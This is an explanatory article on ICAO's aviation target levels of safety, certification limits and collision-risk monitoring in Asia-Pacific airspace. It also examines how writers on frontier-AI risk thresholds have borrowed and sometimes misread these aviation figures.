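# ICAO target levels of safety as a model for frontier-AI risk tolerance

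## What do aviation's safety levels measure, and how were the numbers set?

A target level of safety (TLS) is a numeric accident rate that planners want an aviation system to stay below, usually given in fatal accidents per flight hour. The best-known target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one per 200 million flight hours. It limits the risk that aircraft collide because they have lost their planned spacing in one dimension, whether sideways, along the route or vertically. Writers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) cite this and similar figures to show that an industry can state in advance how much risk it will accept.

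The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that writes common standards for international flight under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Its 193 member states adopt the standards in their own rules or notify ICAO where their rules differ.

People in aviation use "level of safety" to mean at least three things, and a number for one of them means little when applied to another.

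| Concept | What it limits | Who sets it | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target level of safety (TLS), as ICAO uses it for spacing | Collisions between aircraft in an airspace | ICAO and regional planning bodies | 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension |
| Acceptable level of safety (ALoS), later acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) | Whatever a state chooses to track in its aviation services or its whole aviation system | Each state | Several indicators with targets, or a statement in words |
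| Certification limit | Each catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft design | Authorities that approve aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |

### The collision target

Airspace planners use the target level of safety (TLS) to set separation minima, the smallest distance, height or time allowed between two aircraft. Smaller minima let more aircraft share a busy or fuel-saving route but leave less room for error. Planners therefore use a formula called a collision risk model to estimate how often aircraft would collide at a proposed spacing, and compare the result with the TLS. The TLS covers only these collisions, not accidents caused by engine fires, storms or badly flown approaches.

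Even for aircraft spacing, regulators seem to have used probabilistic models to set only some of the minima. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), a joint study by staff of the American aviation regulator, Europe's air traffic organisation and others, found no official sign that anyone used such models to set the minima that controllers apply under radar. Those minima, three and five miles, seem to go back to the width of the blips on early radar screens. According to one account, the three-mile rule was a compromise between a smaller figure suggested by controllers and a larger one suggested by pilots. Mathematical models had a larger role over the oceans, and they contributed to the decision to cut vertical separation from 2,000 to 1,000 feet in parts of the North Atlantic airspace.

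### A state's own level of safety

ALoS is a looser idea. In 2006 ICAO changed Annex 11, the part of its standards that deals with air traffic services. ICAO's *Amendment No. 44 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2006) told each state to establish the acceptable level of safety for those services, and left the form open: the level "may be specified in qualitative or quantitative terms". It gave four examples of measures:

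- a maximum probability of an undesirable event, such as a collision, a loss of separation or a runway incursion;
- a maximum number of accidents per flight hour;
- a maximum number of incidents per aircraft movement;
- a maximum number of valid short-term conflict alerts (automatic warnings that two aircraft are getting too close) per aircraft movement.

A state could therefore adopt a TLS as part of its ALoS, but it could equally use a count of alerts. The guidance accompanying the amendment recommended using several indicators rather than one, and setting targets by weighing what is desirable against what is realistic. It also allowed a state to agree different levels with different operators. Under the amendment, a state may reduce a separation minimum only after a safety assessment has shown that the change will meet an acceptable level of safety. If the nature of the change makes a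 numerical assessment impossible, the assessment may rely on operational judgment.

ICAO later widened the idea from air traffic services to the whole of a country's aviation and added the word "performance". The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* defines the acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) as the level that state authorities agree to achieve for their civil aviation system. The state sets out its ALoSP in its safety programme and expresses it through safety performance indicators, which are measures it follows over time, and targets, which are the values it plans to reach by a given date.

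Britain's level, for example, differs from a TLS in having no rate and no exposure unit (the thing a risk rate is counted per, such as a flight hour). The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) states it as no accidents in commercial air transport that cause serious injury or death, and no serious injuries or deaths among third parties from any aviation activity. This makes more sense as an aim that the state pursues through more specific objectives than as a limit, which the first fatal crash would breach. The CAA adds that different standards are acceptable in different sectors of aviation.

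Annex 19, ICAO's annex on safety management, used to require every state to establish an ALoSP. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) removed that requirement, applicable from 26 November 2026. States must now establish safety performance indicators, with "qualitative means as needed" and with targets "where appropriate". ICAO said it made the change because states had trouble establishing an ALoSP at all, and it expected the aviation community to need two to five years to build the skills for the replacement. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to a regional meeting in Cairo, lists the change as effective since November 2025, a year before it became applicable.

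ICAO has updated the manual more slowly than the annex. In June 2026 it still offered the fourth edition, which contains the old definition. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported that the fifth edition had been delayed into the first half of 2026 and that ICAO intended to publish it before the November date. The duty on each state to declare an ALoSP has gone, but Annex 19 still defines safety as a condition in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

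ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan has also, for some years, included an aspirational goal of zero fatalities in commercial operations by 2030 and beyond. In the current edition, ICAO (2025) links the plan to the strategic goal that every flight be safe and secure. These goals are compatible with publishing a tolerable rate of collisions, which planners need when they choose a spacing because any spacing that lets aircraft share the sky leaves some chance of collision. The FAA/EUROCONTROL paper describes total safety as a goal and accepting a very small accident probability as an economic and physical necessity.

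### The certification limit

The third number, 10⁻⁹, concerns the aircraft itself. Under FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance for large transport aeroplanes, a manufacturer sorts every possible failure condition by how bad its effects would be. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The manufacturer must show that each such condition is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type, and that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limits are looser for milder conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. These figures are approximate, and a result up to three times the catastrophic figure can pass.

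Besides the calculation, the manufacturer must show that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. A result under 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA restricts the numbers to hazards that are "statistically controllable". It also states that the numbers do not represent its accident-rate goals or expectations, so 10⁻⁹ is not the risk that aviation accepts for a flight.

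*System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (a former association of European regulators), covers the same ground as the American text. It says that its methods generally do not apply directly to software, because no one can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing. Regulators instead use industry standards for assessing and controlling software.

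### How the collision target arose

The idea of a numeric target arose in the late 1950s, when the British Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether to approve automatic landing in fog for passenger flights. According to the FAA/EUROCONTROL paper, the Board studied nearly twenty airline landing accidents, mostly of propeller aircraft, and found a rate of about one accident per million landings. It decided that a new system should improve on that rate and must not make it worse. It therefore asked for a design with a predicted failure rate of no more than one in ten million landings, one tenth of the accident rate in normal operations. The Board also made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any failure of the automatic system would cause a fatal accident.

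According to the paper, the Board knew that this kind of analysis was useful for comparing one design with another but had little or no value as a guide to absolute safety. The target was appealing because it started from a rate that aviation had already achieved and required the industry to do better.

In 1975, ICAO's separation panel (the Review of the General Concept of Separation Panel) tested the one-in-ten-million figure a different way, by comparing the risk of flying with ordinary mortality. Using British death rates, the panel estimated the risk of dying in the healthiest age groups at six deaths per ten million person-hours. Air accident data for 1965 to 1973 showed 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million flying hours. The two rates are roughly comparable because a person's risk of dying during an hour on board is about the same as the aircraft's risk of a fatal accident in that hour,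 or slightly lower if some occupants would survive.

The mortality figure looks odd. It comes to about half a percent over the 8,760 hours of a year, several times the death rate of British children and young adults in the 1970s. The retelling may have misstated either the number or the group it describes. An error would matter a little, because six is also the top of the range the exercise produced.

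That range drew on a wider study by several countries, which examined deaths in manufacturing and on railways and roads, general mortality, and many types of air accident. The study found that an appropriate target might be between one and six fatal accidents in 10 million flying hours, or 1 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Meeting that target would mean improving on the 1965 to 1973 record by a factor of between just under two and about ten. The range covered accidents from all causes. Planners were expected to divide this total permitted risk among mechanical failure, mid-air collision and other causes, a division called a risk budget.

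Later planners relied less on the comparison with everyday risk of death and more on the trend in aviation's fatal accident rates, which were falling. They extended that trend into the years when a new system would be in use and based the target on the rate projected for those years. Like the Board, they required the new system to be no worse than the old, but they compared it with a forecast instead of the present record.

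### Two sums

For mid-air collisions of every kind, the budget came to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. Aircraft can lose their planned separation in three dimensions, and the planners gave each an equal share:

1.5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 3 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

The collision total is between 2.5 and 15 percent of the permitted risk from all causes, based on the 1975 range. The total is split equally for convenience, because fixed shares let planners assess a change in vertical spacing without recalculating everything else. Nothing about aircraft or airspace makes the vertical risk the same size as the sideways one.

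A collision normally destroys two aircraft, and the method counts it as two fatal accidents, so the allowed collision rate is half the accident rate. A target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour therefore allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, or one in 400 million flight hours. For all three dimensions together, the limit is one collision in about 133 million hours.

If a region's aircraft flew 10 million hours a year and its risk in one dimension were exactly at the target, it would expect one collision from that cause every 40 years. Regulators could learn little by waiting for collisions that rare, so they have to use a model to compare the risk with the target.

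The certification limit comes from a separate sum, and the JAA guidance sets out every step. Historical evidence put the risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours, and about a tenth of that came from failures of aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse than the tenth:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

This produced a practical difficulty. Nobody could tell whether a design met 10⁻⁷ until someone had analysed all its systems together. The authorities therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and gave each an equal share:

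10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

An engineer can use this figure to check one failure condition at a time, but the total risk then depends on a guess about how many such conditions an aircraft has. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would carry five times the intended risk and still pass every individual check. In practice many conditions will fall well below the limit, which lowers the total.

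The total risk allowed for all system failures is 10⁻⁷, nearly seven times the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ allowed for all collisions. The better-known figures are 10⁻⁹ for technical failures and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions, which makes aviation seem five times more tolerant of collisions. Each of these figures is only a share of its total, and its size depends on how many parts someone chose to divide that total into.

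### Brooker's criticism

Peter Brooker, an air traffic researcher at Cranfield University in England, argued in *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2004) that slices like these do not add up to a coherent budget. He objected that many of the targets were decades old, and that no one had revised them to reflect how much safer flying had become or tied them to a particular future year. He also considered them inconsistent with one another. If one target is stricter than its share of the risk warrants and another is laxer, money is spent meeting the strict one when it would prevent more deaths elsewhere.

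The Air Registration Board's reasoning works only if it starts from the level of safety that aviation has actually achieved, so an outdated target is a serious problem. If accident rates fall and the target doesn't change, a new system can meet the target and still be less safe than the one it replaces.

Brooker thought a consistent, up-to-date set of targets was feasible, and expected it to make some values considerably more demanding. But for collisions between aircraft under radar control, he called the existing TLS over-cautious in *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk* (2004), and proposed 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flying hour as the right "radar TLS" under consistent risk budgeting. He pointed out that this agrees with the JAA guidance on catastrophic system failures, but that is fairly weak support, because the JAA figure rests on the arbitrary assumption of a hundred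 potential failure conditions.

EUROCONTROL largely conceded that the targets are inconsistent. Its guidance document *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* cites ICAO's 5 × 10⁻⁹ per dimension as an existing target, but finds "many gaps and inconsistencies" in the current set across all the accident types and phases of flight that matter to air traffic projects. It then offers a method for building a consistent set from accident data and risk estimates.

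The FAA comes closer to answering the criticism that the numbers are old, although its defence concerns the certification limit and does not address Brooker. It acknowledges that its probability values have not changed since engineers derived them for Concorde, but keeps them because service experience has shown the resulting safety to be acceptable. The FAA credits that record to fail-safe design and to qualitative and quantitative guidance used together, so the record is evidence for all of these together. The record can't show that 10⁻⁹ was the right number, or that a figure several times larger or smaller would have produced a different result.

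Brooker also doubted that a TLS suits every part of aviation. He suggested that the approach of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, may work better for "loosely coupled" systems. The term usually means systems whose parts can fail without quickly bringing down the others. The Executive sorts risks into three groups rather than relying only on one target rate. It treats some risks as intolerable and others as too small to need further action. For those in between, it asks whether the people in charge have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

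## How does aviation check its collision target, and what happens when it is missed?

Collisions are too rare for monitors to check the target by counting them. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of collisions from lost vertical spacing was within the target, they would need about 1.2 billion flight hours without one. At the 2025 level of flying, that would take more than 300 years in the Pacific area that ICAO's regional monitors cover. Monitors therefore measure more frequent events, such as aircraft passing each other or straying from their assigned height, and put the results into a collision risk model.

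The vertical form of the model is used to check the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). This rule lets approved aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, instead of the earlier 2,000, between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet.

### The vertical model

Two aircraft at neighbouring levels on the same route can collide only if they overlap lengthwise, sideways and in height at the same moment. The model takes the rate at which aircraft pass each other, multiplies it by the chances of the other two overlaps, and adds a correction for drift. JASMA (2026), Japan's airspace safety monitoring agency, used this formula for 2025, slightly rearranged here:

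N = Pz(1000) × Py(0) × [F(opp) × K(opp) + F(same) × K(same)]

K = 1 + (λx ÷ Vx) × (Vy ÷ λy + Vz ÷ λz)

| Symbol | Meaning | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| N | Fatal accidents per flight hour from lost vertical spacing on the same route | 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pz(1000) | Chance that two aircraft assigned levels 1,000 feet apart overlap in height | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Py(0) | Chance that two aircraft on the same track overlap sideways | 0.0711 |
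| F(opp), F(same) | Passings per flight hour with aircraft one level away, in opposite and same directions | 0.1226 and 0.0278 |
| K(opp), K(same) | Correction for drift, from the second equation | 1.02 and 1.63 |
| λx, λy, λz | Average aircraft length, width and height | 50, 45 and 14 metres |
| Vx | Average relative speed along the route | 960 knots (opposite), 28.9 knots (same) |
| Vy, Vz | Average relative speeds sideways and vertically | 11.6 and 1.5 knots |

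The 1 in the second equation covers aircraft that already overlap sideways and in height when they meet. The other terms cover aircraft that drift into each other while passing. Aircraft flying in opposite directions pass in about a fifth of a second, so drift adds only 2 percent. An overtaking aircraft takes almost seven seconds to pass, so drift adds 63 percent.

Crossing routes need a different calculation. ICAO's *The Collision Risk Model for the Vertical Dimension*, which covers the Caribbean and South America, treats aircraft as boxes when they share a track and as upright cylinders when their routes cross. It also includes versions of the model for aircraft that descend through other levels without clearance and for formation flights. In Japan, crossing routes added 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the risk from imperfect height-keeping, bringing it to 0.35 × 10⁻⁹.

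The height-overlap figure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is the most that ICAO allows, and JASMA did not measure it in Japanese traffic. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) sets out where it came from. Planners began with a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions caused by height-keeping errors. They assumed busy airspace, with 2.5 opposite-direction passings per flight hour and a sideways overlap chance of 0.058:

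2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (2.5 × 0.058) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

The planners then turned this figure into requirements for aircraft. For example, fewer than two in every thousand height-keeping errors may exceed 300 feet. JASMA therefore assumes that aircraft only just meet the standard, and its estimate is low because aircraft pass each other much less often in Japanese airspace than the planners assumed.

Some of the other inputs are old. JASMA's sideways-overlap figure is partly based on radar data from 2001 and 2002, and two of its relative speeds come from April 1994. More accurate navigation since then would make sideways overlap more likely, because aircraft that follow the same line precisely are more often directly above one another. An outdated value could therefore make the risk look too low. However, the formula leaves out last-second escapes after a pilot sees the other aircraft or an onboard system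 gives a warning, which makes the estimate more cautious.

### Equipment errors and human errors

Technical risk, the risk from height-keeping errors, has its own limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and comes mainly from the altimeter system. The crew and the controller both rely on the altimeter's reading and can miss an error in it, so monitoring agencies measure aircraft heights independently with ground stations, satellite positioning or equipment carried on board. Operators must have a representative sample of their fleets measured at least every two years or every 1,000 flight hours.

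ICAO's separation panel used only the technical limit when it judged in 1988 that 1,000-foot spacing was feasible. In March 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to introduce the spacing, and planners there decided that human mistakes deserved at least as much attention as equipment errors. ICAO dates the overall vertical limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for RVSM to that decision. Monitors now compare the overall limit with the sum of technical and operational risk. Operational risk, which has no limit of its own, comes from events such as a crew climbing without clearance, a controller passing on the wrong level, or turbulence pushing an aircraft off its level.

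To estimate operational risk, JASMA keeps the rest of the formula and replaces the height-overlap chance with one based on time spent at wrong levels. In 2025 it counted 23 relevant deviations in Japanese airspace, with a total duration of half an hour. Two aircraft at the same nominal level have a 0.54 chance of overlapping in height, so the new figure is:

(0.50 hours × 0.54) ÷ 1,884,750 flight hours ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷

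JASMA's operational risk estimate was 2.86 × 10⁻⁹, about eight times the figure for height-keeping errors. Its total estimate was 3.21 × 10⁻⁹, within the target. Half an hour of flying at wrong levels accounted for almost nine tenths of the year's estimated risk.

### The 2025 results

Asia-Pacific monitoring agencies brought their estimates to Bangkok in mid-2026. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026) gives these vertical risks, in units of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour:

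| Area | Flying hours | Technical | Operational | Total | Against target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 3,840,508 | 0.22 | 5.45 | 5.67 | Above |
| Asia | 11,115,453 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.55 | Below |

The Pacific figure corresponds to about 0.022 fatal accidents a year. Each collision counts as two accidents, so this means one collision in roughly 92 years. The target rate would mean one in 104 years, a difference too small to detect from accident records.

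The Pacific area missed the target by much more in 2024. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026), which the monitoring agencies prepared, puts that year's estimate at 15.53 × 10⁻⁹, almost three times the 2025 estimate. The area's estimates were above the target in 2016 and rose every year until 2019. Asia's estimates have been below the target since 2021.

Reported height deviations totalled about 383 minutes in the Pacific and 384 minutes in Asia. Asia had almost three times the flying hours and more than five times as many deviations, so the average Pacific deviation lasted much longer. One Pacific deviation lasted 64 minutes, a sixth of the area's total. Distance from radar is a likely reason. JASMA found that weather-related deviations lasted about five minutes longer over the ocean than over land, apparently because controllers took longer to notice them.

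Whether an area misses the target also depends on where its boundary lies. The Pacific area combines Japanese airspace, which has a risk of 3.21 × 10⁻⁹, with airspace that an American agency monitors, which has a risk of 8.05 × 10⁻⁹. Combining the Pacific and Asia into one area would give an average of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, well within the target, without making any flight safer.

Indonesia also met the target. *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Jakarta and Ujung Pandang Flight Information Regions* (2026), by AAMA, the Australian agency that monitors Indonesian airspace, gives a total risk of 2.17 × 10⁻⁹ in both its summary and its results table. One sentence in the report puts the total above the target, but this appears to be a slip.

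### What follows a missed target

When the risk exceeds the target, ICAO advises regional planning groups to find out what is driving it and take remedial action to bring it down. The advice has no deadline. In the Asia-Pacific region, much of this work goes through a list of "hot spots". Monitors look for clusters of deviations on a map, and a cluster goes on the list if it meets any one of three tests:

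- it has an unusually large share of the region's deviations;
- it has an unusually large share of the region's operational risk;
- its own risk is at or above 5 × 10⁻⁹.

A place can therefore be a hot spot even when the wider area meets the target, as happened with a stretch of Indonesian airspace in 2026. To come off the list, a hot spot must fail all three tests for hot-spot status for at least two years running, and the states concerned must show that their remedies worked. The 2026 list had 13 hot spots, nine of them dating from 2015.

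The busy routes between Hawaii and mainland North America have been on the list since 2019. *2025 Central East Pacific Traffic Flow Assessment (Hot Spot N)* (2026), by PARMO, the agency responsible for the American-monitored part of the Pacific, traces most of the risk there to flights that controllers in Honolulu hand over to controllers in Oakland, California. A task force found in 2021 that Honolulu's system could not update an aircraft's flight details and forward them. Oakland's system may then reserve airspace in the wrong place, leaving the aircraft unprotected until a controller corrects the entry.

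A new system should fix this, but the FAA delayed it for many years because other work had higher priority, and now plans to introduce it in 2027. Until then, Honolulu controllers work out arrival times by hand and pass them on. Oakland has trained its controllers to correct the entries and given them a tool that shows possible conflicts when they run it.

PARMO's estimates for these routes, in units of 10⁻⁹, have been above the target of 5 in every year since 2018:

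| Year | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 23.7 |
| 2019 | 16.4 |
| 2020 | 17.3 |
| 2021 | 23.7 |
| 2022 | 21.2 |
| 2023 | 12.0 |
| 2024 | 15.1 |
| 2025 | 6.4 |

PARMO lists the regional group's response as "Continue Monitoring" for every year from 2018 to 2024. The hot spot was still on the list in 2026, although the group's table describes its risk as below the hot-spot criteria. PARMO's figures contradict that description.

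PARMO credits the estimate's drop in 2025 to the controllers' corrective measures. That year it also changed how it measures the duration of some deviations. If a controller had asked an aircraft for its position before correcting the entry, PARMO counted the deviation as ending at the time of the request. The change is defensible, since the request shows that someone was already checking, but it shortens the recorded durations and so lowers the estimate. PARMO does not separate the effect of the new method from that of the corrective measures.

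The regional group did not suspend 1,000-foot separation in response to the missed target in the Pacific. None of the four conclusions and decisions it adopted or drafted in 2026 dealt with the miss. Its guidance does say that controllers may suspend the rule temporarily when forecasters predict severe turbulence.

A return to 2,000-foot spacing might not have helped much, because ICAO does not expect the frequency of human errors to depend on the separation minimum. An aircraft that arrives where Oakland's controllers do not expect it can meet another aircraft at the same level, however far apart the levels are. Wider spacing would also leave fewer levels for the same traffic. There were sound reasons to keep flying while engineers and controllers worked on the fault. In practice, though, the target has prompted repairs without limiting operations, since traffic on these routes kept permission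 to use the spacing during the eight years that collision risk exceeded the target.

### Dependence on reports

Estimates of operational risk depend on the deviations that controllers, crews and states report. Unreported deviations add nothing to the estimate, and a few omissions can change a result. In Japan, about 19 more minutes at wrong levels, out of nearly 1.9 million flight hours in 2025, would have pushed the total risk estimate above the target.

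ICAO's regional group therefore tracks how often each area reports. Its figures count sideways and lengthwise deviations as well as vertical ones, and a lower number means more frequent reporting:

| Airspace | Flying hours per report, 2024 | Flying hours per report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,568 | 2,092 |
| Indonesia | 5,379 | 4,349 |
| Pacific, American-monitored | 8,264 | 7,823 |
| China | 15,149 | 9,336 |
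| Southwest Pacific | 17,538 | 11,013 |
| Japan | 25,387 | 19,067 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 20,309 | 36,979 |
| Southeast Asia | 42,001 | 46,259 |
| All areas | 14,937 | 13,309 |

South Korea reported deviations 22 times as often per flying hour as Southeast Asia. Differences in traffic and route layout could explain part of this gap and differences in willingness to report another part, but the figures don't show how much each contributes. ICAO describes the small overall increase in reporting as an improvement, which makes sense if most areas miss some deviations. But the drop in reports from South Asia and the Indian Ocean could mean that controllers made fewer mistakes or that they reported fewer of them.

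The agency that monitors much of Asia said at the meeting that some deviations might be going unreported, because six of its airspaces, including Delhi and Hanoi, had sent several monthly reports showing no deviations over the past three years. Myanmar sent no reports of height deviations for 2025, and Afghanistan has sent no data since August 2021. The regional group's sanction is to recommend that such states be added to, or kept on, a list of air navigation deficiencies.

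The estimated risk can fall even when the number of reports rises. In Indonesia, reports almost doubled, from 102 to 196, while the estimate fell slightly, from 2.25 to 2.17 × 10⁻⁹. Many of the reports described errors that controllers caught in time, which count as zero risk. AAMA also corrected how it adds up the levels that aircraft cross without clearance, so the two years are not fully comparable.

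Automatic detection reduces reliance on people reporting their own or their colleagues' mistakes. Between Honolulu and Oakland, a computer script now files a report for every handover error. In 2025 it found 80 on the Hawaii routes. Controllers had corrected 43 of them before the aircraft reached the boundary, and the other 37 went into the risk estimate. An area with automatic detection can have a higher estimated risk than an equally safe area that relies on voluntary reports.

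## How have writers on frontier AI used the aviation numbers?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies and regulators state in advance how much risk they will accept, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, given as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a model needs further safety measures.

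They mainly argue that a risk threshold addresses harm to the public directly, while a capability threshold relies on a proxy for it. They found that companies set capability thresholds mostly by asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and give little attention to how likely that harm is. The resulting thresholds can be too strict if, for example, criminals cannot get access to the model. A shared unit such as expected deaths would also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, although they concede that risk estimates alone would achieve this.

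A company that has committed to a risk threshold will find it harder to ignore an estimate above it, or to decide afterwards that whatever level it found was acceptable. Regulators who limit the risk also don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can find better ones as the technology changes.

Even so, the authors consider current risk estimates too unreliable for companies to decide on a release just by comparing an estimate with a number. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. ICAO's regional groups respond to a missed collision target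 in a fairly similar way, by taking corrective action without stopping flights.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps from a risk limit to a capability threshold. The numbers below are invented to show how the steps connect:

1. **Set the limit.** Releasing the model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.
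2. **Build a risk model**, which traces the path from the model's abilities to the harm. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a group with access to the model makes a serious attempt, and that the group would have a 1 percent chance of success without the model's help.
3. **Find the ability at which the risk reaches the limit.** Since 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005, the model may raise the group's chance of success by half a percentage point, to 1.5 percent. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts expect the chance to pass that figure.

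A model above the threshold needs safeguards. If these block the model's help in nine out of ten attempts, the help could be ten times as effective before the risk reached the limit. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed number of attackers. If the yearly chance of an attempt were 20 percent instead of 2, the limit would allow the model to raise the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points.

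The link between test results and real attacks relies on expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Murray showed security experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack.

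Whoever sets the limit must also decide what it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would fit the business cycle, but point out that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also explain that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which hardly changed the total. ICAO's planners did the reverse, dividing a single collision budget among three dimensions.

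### What the proposal takes from aviation

The paper's aviation figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, comes from 1988 FAA guidance. It is the American certification limit for aircraft systems, not ICAO's target level of safety (TLS) for collisions. The paper presents it as the limit for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, but does not make clear that it applies to each failure condition separately. The European regulators' derivation allowed 10⁻⁷ for all such conditions together, so anyone who reads 10⁻⁹ as the total will think the intended limit on system failures is a hundred times stricter than it is.

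This does little harm to the paper's argument, which uses aviation only as an example of an industry with published numeric limits, but it would matter if a regulator copied the number.

The paper cites ICAO twice, both times using the *Safety Management Manual* (2018). It lists the manual among documents in which regulators "mandate or recommend specific risk thresholds", and cites it for the statement that aviation has thresholds per flight hour. The manual explains the acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP), which each state sets for itself, so it is a weak source for either point.

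The manual's sample probability scale has five levels, described in words from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". A sample matrix combines these levels with five grades of severity to sort risks into intolerable, tolerable and acceptable. ICAO presents these tables as examples for organisations to adapt. The manual's sample rates measure runway excursions per million movements or poorly stabilised approaches per 1,000 landings.

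ICAO does use limits per flight hour in its documents on aircraft spacing, including its manual on 1,000-foot separation. Citing one of those documents would have supported the claim about flight hours and also introduced the target level of safety (TLS).

### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk. One is to look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Another, which most regulators seem to have used, is to copy limits from other industries or countries. This may be why so many use one in a million per year as the limit for an individual's risk of death.

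Copying existing limits gives much less consistent results for large accidents. In a survey that the paper cites, a British body dealing with the transport of dangerous substances accepts a yearly chance of 10⁻⁶ for an accident that kills 1,000 people, while a Swiss authority dealing with fixed installations and tunnels requires 10⁻¹¹. An AI regulator could therefore copy either of two limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

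The third way is cost-benefit analysis, which Koessler and colleagues think AI may need because its benefits may be greater than any other industry's. Few regulators have done it systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit an activity must bring for each expected death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They took this ratio from aviation because of its good data and safety record, but did not use the TLS or the certification limit. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances.

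Regulators must also decide how much worse a large disaster is than several small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit permits a yearly chance of 10⁻⁵ for an accident with 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for one with 100, and 10⁻⁹ for one with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted chance a hundredfold. ICAO's collision target counts fatal accidents the same however many people die in them. The Dutch rule is the more useful model for AI in this respect, because much of the concern about AI is about very large disasters.

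### Later borrowings

Later writers also cite the certification limit, but for different purposes. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan mention the FAA's limit of one in a billion flight hours and describe ICAO as the body that sets global standards. They are mainly interested in who decides what risk is acceptable. They find that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the requirements, whereas AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves.

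That argument does not depend on the aviation number. Medicines regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh each product's benefits to patients against its possible harms, and do not decide by a single accident rate. The comparison is better evidence that public authorities should make the decision than that they should express it as a single number.

Touzet and colleagues borrow methods from aviation, pointing to ICAO's system of safety management and the risk matrix in the *Safety Management Manual*. They outline an arrangement in which developers estimate the harm from an AI system and regulators compare the estimate with a preset limit. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, who combine six levels of harm with bands of likelihood because precise probabilities are hard to justify for new and rare events. That proposal resembles ICAO's matrix more than either of aviation's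 well-known numbers.

Touzet and colleagues date aviation's move towards probabilistic methods to the late 1990s. That date fits safety management systems, but British regulators had set a numeric failure rate for automatic landing about forty years earlier.

Writers on frontier AI also borrow aviation's fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. They cite such rules to argue that AI developers should have to prove that the most severe harms cannot happen, though they accept that nobody can yet prove this for current systems. This demand is stricter than aviation's own rules. The engine rule ensures that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, and the certification rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which still leaves some chance of a crash.

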